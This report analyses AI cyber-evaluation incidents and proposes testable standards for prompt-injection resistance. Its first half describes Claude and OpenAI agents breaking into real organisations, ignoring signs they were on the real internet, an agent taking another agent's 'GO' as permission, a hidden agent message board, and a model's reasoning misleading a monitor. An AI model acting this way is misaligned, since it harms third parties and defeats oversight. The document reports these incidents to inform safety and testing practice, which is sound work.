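Anthropic gave its Claude models "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, a security-testing firm in Tel Aviv, built and operated the environments. To measure the models' full abilities, Anthropic supplied them without the safeguards it adds to its products.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed on 30 July 2026 that the models had internet access, although their prompts said they had none. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the misconfiguration.

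AI models broke into three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a third organisation, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

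Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed one of its own. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, identified the three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

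A later assessment by Anthropic supports that criticism. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic did not find it until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. According to the assessment, Opus 4.7 also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

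In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It now thinks the models were also reckless in pursuing their task and disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet. This affects who is responsible, because Anthropic shared the set-up with Irregular but trained the models itself. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

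Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its staff check fictional company names against real ones but missed a little-known domain, and that the problem affected a few of its customers. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), Irregular also operated the environments in incidents that Meta and OpenAI disclosed, and a spokesperson attributed the Meta incident to the same issue.

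Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic reports a different scenario for each of the three incidents it disclosed in July. If Anthropic is right, checking one company name more carefully would not have protected the other two networks.

### OpenAI's test and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was the developer, tester and host when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model.

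OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but their environment relied on an internal service with vulnerabilities that the company didn't know about. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in these evaluations.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset server workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also misused an account on another company's service and an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal.

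Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it but did not know whose system it was. It had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and report the incident to law enforcement. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines.

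OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the incident to its own agents. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found that the internal service had been compromised. They made repairs, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

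The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the decision of 27 June and the repairs of 5 July, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of both.

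### Who held each duty

In a conventional penetration test, the owner of the target gives permission first. The parties then agree on written rules of engagement, which usually specify what the testers may attack, when they must stop and whom they must contact if something goes wrong. NIST's SP 800-53A requires a test plan to define rules of engagement.

The table shows how duties in Anthropic's tests appear to have been divided, judging by the two companies' accounts. The last column comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which lists practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

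| Duty | Who held it | What went wrong | Practice since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written authorisation | Developer and tester, for the fictional targets only | No owner of a real system had agreed to an attack | None listed |
| Scope | Developer and tester | No prompt limited where the model could search | Every prompt states the permitted targets, actions and networks |
| Isolation | Host, with checks by the developer | The environment had internet access | No internet by default, and a check before every evaluation |
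| Monitoring | Developer and tester | Neither noticed the attacks at the time | Continuous monitoring of reasoning, actions and network activity |
| Stop procedure | Developer and tester | No outside control ended the runs | The monitor alerts a person and ends the run |
| Notice to third parties | Developer, with the tester's help | Victims heard months after the earliest attacks | None listed |

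OpenAI held all these duties in its own test, so there was no partner with whom it could have a misunderstanding. Even so, the leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the agents' improvised message board, which another team had seen signs of in May.

Authorisation and scope are easy to confuse. Irregular says the model's instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the test network. A human tester would probably have tested only those addresses. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

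Better instructions might not have stopped Mythos 5. In similar reruns, it continued its attack until it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If somebody has misconfigured the network, the second sentence is false, but the first still sets a limit.

OpenAI's agents accepted permission from each other. One paused because it doubted it was allowed to attack Hugging Face, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Rules of engagement for agents should therefore specify which people can authorise a change of scope, and the test software should enforce that rule.

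Monitoring is difficult because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make. Irregular says that existing tools flag most of a model's legitimate actions, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Network traffic is easier to judge because any connection from a sealed environment to the public internet is a problem, whatever the model was trying to do.

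A model's explanation can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that its new after-the-fact monitors, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour.

A stop procedure should also let the agent end the task itself. The early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Before the ExploitGym incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable. That will help, but a solvable task can still be too hard for a particular model, so the agent also needs permission to give up.

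### Sealed tests and realistic tests

The standards contain little guidance on isolating tests. ETSI's baseline, EN 304 223, has a provision for separate development environments (5.2.2-3) but none for isolating a test. The planned contents of ISO/IEC's red-teaming specification don't mention isolation either. Under OWASP's testing guide, tests should use the same tools and permissions as in production, which makes them more realistic. A tester can do this fairly safely for the parcel assistant by using a copy of the system and a test order database, but an agent instructed to break into systems needs much stronger isolation.

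Irregular, one of the testers that want internet access, argues that a test without it can underestimate the risk because real attackers use the internet. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed access. Agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real maintainers of open-source software. The institute said that the attempts failed, that it found no real-world harm and that no model escaped its sandbox.

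That exercise needed an open network, so its safety depended on limiting its scope, monitoring it and being able to stop it. Anthropic's practices allow exceptions to the no-internet rule for such tests. For unreleased models, Anthropic and the evaluator must first decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. The practices don't require anyone outside the two companies to check that judgement.

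Developers will probably work with outside testers more often, partly because the EU's Code of Practice calls for independent evaluators. If there were standard rules of engagement, each developer and tester wouldn't have to work out how to divide their duties. The rules could also include the two duties that Anthropic's list omits.

### Restarting the tests

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. By 31 August, it had resumed both. It had added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, and had put high-risk internal cyber tests under stronger isolation. Before an evaluation begins, external testers must also have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

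Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It plans to document each test's set-up with its customers and to recheck fictional names before every run, because someone may have registered a matching domain since the previous run.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in evaluations where its more capable models use tools. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, responders let the run continue even though they had already linked the alert to agents misusing the internal service. OpenAI is also defining who can stop or restart a run and who coordinates notifying affected parties.

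These are the companies' own rules, and outsiders need access to check whether they work. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, and may examine transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees also have access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings on incidents without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. These terms give METR much more freedom to examine missed warnings than the one-week window OpenAI set.

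## Comparing the cases, and rewriting one requirement so that it can be tested

The table compares the five cases, from the author of each requirement to the event that makes a new test due.

| | ETSI baseline | ISO/IEC 27090 and TS 42119-7 | NIST SP 800-53 | OWASP AISVS | EU AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirement | The AI security committee | The security subcommittee, as guidance only | NIST | Project volunteers | EU legislators, with detail from CEN-CENELEC |
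| Who writes the test | The same committee, in TS 104 216 | A joint group on AI and software engineering | NIST writes the procedure; the assessor writes the attack | Contributors to the wiki and the AI Exchange | CEN-CENELEC in outline; the provider in detail |
| Is the test binding? | No | No | No; organisations can tailor it | No | No, but a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity |
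| Who may perform it | Developers and operators; independent testers are only recommended | No limit in the published scope | The organisation or an independent assessor | Anyone | The provider for most Annex III uses; a notified body for some biometric systems and products |
| What a verdict rests on | The tester's own criteria until TS 104 216 is in use | No pass mark in the guidance or the planned contents | Documents, interviews and tests | Evidence for each requirement; for prompt injection, severity and likelihood | Technical documentation and acceptance criteria |
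| What triggers a retest | A new release; a major update only as a recommendation | Nothing yet; the draft will give advice on the lifecycle | The organisation's monitoring plan | Each deployment, and regular intervals | A substantial modification |

None of the five has a binding test. In each case, the organisation being tested, or an assessor it may have hired, chooses the attacks and usually the pass mark.

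A test can be open to everyone and still be specific. Suppliers, laboratories and organisations that buy the devices can all use the test cases for ETSI's consumer-device standard (ETSI, 2021).

### Should the test be in a separate document?

ISO/IEC's drafting guide *Conformity assessment* (2009) advises standards writers to separate requirements from the rules for assessing them. It recommends that a product standard leave out who should assess the product and what mark it may carry, but allows sampling and test methods to stay next to the requirement. It also recommends writing a requirement as an outcome, with limiting values, tolerances and a way to verify it where these are relevant.

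A new edition followed in February 2026. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), distinguishes three kinds of content: requirements for the product, methods for a particular activity such as a test, and rules for the assessment as a whole. ETSI's provision on withstanding attacks contains only product requirements, with no limiting values.

The best reason to put the test in a separate document is that a committee can then add attacks quickly, without reopening the requirement. National standards bodies took three months just to vote on ETSI's baseline, and the results of adaptive attacks show how quickly a fixed list of attacks goes out of date.

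One requirement may also need several tests. Indirect prompt injection could reach the parcel assistant through a delivery note, a CV screener through white text in a CV, and an email agent through its inbox. One requirement can cover all three systems, but a laboratory needs different accounts, documents and attacks to test each one.

Separation can also help testers stay independent. If AI companies have a lot of influence over the requirements, a different group can write tests that those companies wouldn't have chosen. 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile phone standards, provides a precedent with its dedicated test working group, which Genoud (2026) describes in *Testing the conformance of mobile devices implemented based on the 3GPP standards*. ETSI's testing centre, where Genoud works, also tries out standards on real implementations, which can expose an ambiguous requirement before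 anyone relies on it.

However, putting the test in a separate document doesn't guarantee an independent tester. Under the AI Act, the provider of a CV screener will assess its own product whichever document contains the test.

The main argument against separation is that nobody can fail a requirement that has no test. If a customer complains that the parcel assistant didn't "withstand" an attack, the retailer can point to any defence it installed and argue that it complied.

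The EU faced the same problem with radio equipment. In the talk *TC CYBER*, Ambrosini (2021), an expert on ETSI's cybersecurity committee, argued that a harmonised standard can include only security requirements with a clear pass or fail. He classed penetration testing as subjective because its results leave some doubt. He accepted that this restriction would limit what the radio law could achieve, and that other laws would have to provide the remaining assurance.

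Applied to AI, Ambrosini's rule would keep ETSI's provision on cryptographic hashes and drop the one on withstanding attacks. That would give up a lot for legal certainty, since a system can pass the hash check and still leak a customer's address. It seems better to remove as much judgement as possible from the attack test by fixing the attacker, the effort and the pass mark beforehand. Some doubt would remain because testers differ in skill.

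The other objection is that whoever picks the test sets the real standard. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports results for several fixed attack templates against Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same 949 pairs of user tasks and malicious tasks. A direct instruction succeeded 0.53% of the time, and a template called "Important Instructions" succeeded 23.6% of the time. If a requirement allowed a measured attack success rate of up to 1%, the model would pass with the first template and fail with the second, at more than 20 times the limit.

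The arguments from speed and variety are good reasons to keep the list of attacks out of the standard. They don't apply to the pass mark, because the risk a customer should have to accept doesn't change when somebody invents a new attack. A standard should therefore set the pass mark, and a separate method should explain how to measure against it.

To make the method binding, the standard also needs to refer to it in its normative text. ISO/IEC explain that a reference without a date normally means the latest version. With an undated reference, new attacks would become part of the test as soon as a version of the method containing them was published. A product could then fail next year under an unchanged requirement, so every test report would have to name the version of the method.

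### Defining the system, the attacker and the tester

Suppose a standard contains the sentence "The system shall withstand indirect prompt injection", and a laboratory has to test the parcel assistant against it. The attack is the delivery-note attack from OWASP's test, which sends the neighbour's order details to the attacker through the web address of an image. The limits below are examples, and a real standard or sector profile would need to set its own.

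"The system" has to mean one identifiable version, including the model, system prompt, tools, permissions and filters. *Decision Hijacking* (2026), a study of attacks on a model that chooses from a list of permitted actions, required every call in its main experiments to use version 1.13.0 of the model. It treated a mismatch as a failure and also logged the exact requests and responses. The retailer's laboratory would need similar records because the AI company might update its hosted model during the test.

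"Withstand" has no meaning until the standard specifies an attacker. For the parcel assistant, the attacker could be a customer who can write delivery notes and knows how the assistant works, but can't sign in to the neighbour's account or reach the database. The attacker is trying to get any part of the neighbour's order record.

The tester should know at least as much as this attacker, so the retailer has to provide the system prompt and a description of the defences. It also has to provide test accounts and a copy of the assistant in a sealed environment.

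The tester runs a large sample of separate attempts, each with a different delivery note in a new conversation, to estimate how often attacks succeed. The tester also red-teams the assistant, adapting each note to its earlier replies. The standard could require at least 20 working days of red teaming, the period that the EU's Code of Practice treats as a sign of sufficient time for most risks. The report should name any model that carried out the attacks, since the choice of model can change the result completely.

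The two kinds of work need separate counts. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats an adaptive attack that runs over several rounds as one trial with a fixed budget. By that definition, a red team that makes 150 attempts in each of 20 campaigns has completed 20 trials rather than 3,000.

### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers define a successful attack in different ways. In *AttackEval* (2026), an attack succeeds if the prompt gets past the defence and reaches the model. A note that got past the parcel assistant's filter would count as a success even if the model ignored it.

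*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, checks whether the model obeyed the injected text that the detector missed. The study also runs the model on the same documents without the attack and subtracts the rate at which it behaves the same way. *The Framing Gap* (2026) builds the comparison into each trial. The agent reads a clean page and a poisoned one, and the attack counts as successful only if the agent behaves safely on the first and leaks data on the second.

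*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) counts any unauthorised side effect caused by a tool-using agent as a successful attack. This definition suits the parcel assistant because the harm comes from what the system does, regardless of what the model writes about it.

The standard could count an attack as successful if any part of another customer's order record reaches a third party. The tester would create an order with an invented number that appears nowhere else, and set up a stand-in for the attacker's image server inside the sealed network. If the number reaches that server, the attack has succeeded, and software can record this without anyone interpreting the assistant's answer. The tester would need separate markers for the name and address, and would have to search for encoded versions of each marker.

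This definition leaves out some harms. A note could make the assistant tell the neighbour that a parcel was lost, so the attacker could collect it. No data would leave the system, so the standard would need a separate requirement to cover false answers.

### The threshold and the number of attempts

If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5%:

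p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 300 clean attempts, the bound is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, a tester would have less than a 5% chance of seeing 300 clean attempts. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the tester needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), or about 2,995, clean attempts.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a true success rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table combines the two calculations.

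| Clean attempts in the test | 95% upper bound per attempt | Attacker's chance in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

A threshold therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If the retailer could hold each attacker to ten notes, 585 clean attempts would be enough evidence that the chance of a successful attack is below 5%. The limit would have to apply across accounts, since an attacker could otherwise open ten accounts and send 100 notes. The example uses a threshold of 0.1% per attempt.

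Testers should report which bound they use. The formula above is one-sided because only a high rate matters here. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, uses a two-sided version for unanimous results. That version would give an upper bound of 1.2% for 300 attempts with no successes. *Learning to Inject* uses another common method, the Wilson interval. One of its templates never succeeded in 144 attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the interval extends to 2.6%.

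Some notes will be more persuasive than others, so the chance of success will vary between attempts. *Learning to Inject* acknowledges this variation between test cases. When there are no successes, the formula still gives a valid upper bound on the average rate across the cases tested, as long as the attempts are independent. However, a particular note could work every time even if the average is low.

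### Usefulness, the verdict and the next test

An assistant that refuses to answer any question would pass every attack test. The standard should therefore also require the assistant, in the same configuration, to complete a minimum share of routine requests correctly, such as 90%. Some of these requests should involve genuine delivery notes, or the retailer could pass by blocking all notes. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports completed harmless tasks and wrongly blocked actions alongside the attack success rate, and a buyer would need all three.

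Checking that an agent did useful work can be harder than checking for a leak. *Cortex* doesn't give a combined score for safety and usefulness in live tests because a marker in the transcript can't prove that the agent completed the user's task. For the parcel assistant, the tester can check usefulness by comparing each answer with the order database.

Next, the method needs a rule for turning the results into a verdict. In this example, the assistant passes the sampling test only if all 2,995 attempts are clean, and fails if any attempt is confirmed to have succeeded. The result is inconclusive if the model version changes or the stand-in server stops working during the test.

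This rule is so strict that an assistant with a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, would pass only about 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000. A plan that allows one success would pass good products more often, but it needs about 4,740 attempts to support the same claim.

The laboratory has to choose its plan before the test begins. If it planned 2,995 attempts but extended the test to 4,742 whenever it saw exactly one success, an assistant exactly at the 0.1% limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the laboratory could keep extending the test after every disappointing result, false passes would be even more frequent.

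Red-team results need a different rule, because a team that makes thousands of attempts may succeed by luck. When a note works, the tester could send it another 300 times, each in a new conversation. A note that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of working at least once in those 300 attempts. If the note works again, the assistant fails. If it doesn't, the tester records the note and adds similar ones to the pool for the next sample.

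The standard also has to specify when a pass expires. Bisconti and Galisai warn that repeating a full evaluation after every change can be too expensive. They recommend deciding in advance which changes require a new evaluation, and separating what an organisation can monitor continuously from what needs a periodic test or formal reassessment.

For the parcel assistant, a new model, tool, permission, filter or source of outside text could trigger the full test. A small edit to the system prompt might need only a shorter one. The retailer should also run the full test every six months, even if it has changed nothing, because attackers will have better models and techniques by then.

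### The requirement after the rewrite

Put together, the requirement might read:

> In the configuration identified in its technical file, the assistant shall not send any part of a customer's order record to a third party in more than 0.1% of an attacker's attempts. The attacker can write delivery notes and knows the assistant's design, but cannot access the customer's account or the database. The operator shall demonstrate that the assistant meets this limit with 95% confidence, using the current version of the testing method. In the same configuration, the assistant shall correctly complete at least 90% of ordinary requests. A red team that knows the assistant's design shall test it for at least 20 working days, and the assistant fails if the team finds a repeatable attack. The operator shall repeat the full test at least every six months and after any change to the model, tools, permissions,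 filters or sources of outside text.

The rewritten requirement is much longer than the original sentence, and a general standard for all AI systems couldn't include delivery notes or a single threshold. But it could require every sector profile to fill in the same eight parts, which the next table divides between the standard and the method.

| Part | In the standard | In the testing method |
|---|---|---|
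| Version and configuration | The components that the operator must identify | How to check the version and log each attempt |
| Threat model | What the attacker can reach, knows and wants | Current types of attack and ways to generate notes |
| Tester's access and effort | Knowledge of the design; 20 working days | Attacking models, tools and the budget for each campaign |
| Definition of success | Any part of an order record reaches a third party | Planted order numbers and a stand-in server |
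| Threshold | 0.1% per attempt, with 95% confidence | A sample of 2,995 different notes |
| Floor on useful performance | 90% of ordinary requests | The set of requests and how to score the answers |
| Verdict rule | A repeatable red-team attack is a fail | The number of repeats and the grounds for an inconclusive result |
| Retest trigger | The list of changes and the six-month limit | Which attacks to rerun after a smaller change |

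The text doesn't specify who performs the test. This follows ISO/IEC's view that the supplier, the purchaser or an independent body should be able to apply the same requirement. A law or contract can then require an independent laboratory. Otherwise, the retailer could run the whole test itself, but would have much less room to choose an easy test.

### Attacks outside the sample

The 0.1% bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample. In *The Framing Gap*, the older model GPT-4o mini resisted nine types of attack in all 20 trials of each. If a tester treated those 180 trials as one sample, the upper bound would be 1.7%. The tenth type, which the paper calls "tool-selection", succeeded in all 20 trials, so a tester who left it out would have reported a low bound that did not apply to it.

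More attempts of the same kind don't solve this problem. Suppose a tester writes 30 notes, sends each one 100 times, and none works. If each note either always works or never works, the 3,000 attempts provide no more information than 30 would, and the upper bound on the share of notes that work is still 9.5%. *Cortex* warns that conclusions about a wider population of cases require a representative sample. *Decision Hijacking* accounts for some of the dependence between attempts by resampling its results across attacker goals and user contexts, which widens the margin of error when results vary between them.

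Attackers also have no reason to pick notes at random, which limits any estimate based on a sample, including NIST's generalized accuracy. Red teaming partly addresses this because the team can look for types of attack that the laboratory's pool of notes doesn't contain. Any it finds can be added to every later test. But when a red team finds nothing, the statistical evidence is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. If 20 campaigns all find nothing, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds is about 14%, even if the team made 3,000 attempts. That bound applies only to campaigns by similarly skilled attackers with the same budget.

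Inspecting the design can rule out some attacks without a sample. For the parcel assistant, the inspector would trace every way text in a delivery note could affect a request to an outside server. If the neighbour's browser loads images only from the retailer's own servers, the attack through an image address can't work, whatever the note says. The inspector would still have to look for other routes, such as links and emails.

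The tester can then check the safeguard directly by assuming that the model has already obeyed the attacker. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* takes a similar approach. It simulates the model, with an assumed chance of following each malicious instruction, but uses real software to run the security checks and search for ways around them. The attacks include hiding an extra recipient in a list and using a web address that looks like a trusted site's. The simulation can expose mistakes in the rules meant to stop the action the attacker wants, but it can't show how often a real model would obey.

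Mathematical proof can go further for some properties. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess whether a neural network is robust. The assessment can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, and the standard is meant to complement statistical testing. Defining every misleading delivery note precisely enough for such a proof seems infeasible. A rule such as "load images only from these servers" is much easier to define, so the retailer should rely on such rules where it can and use the 2,995 attempts to test behaviour the rules don't control.
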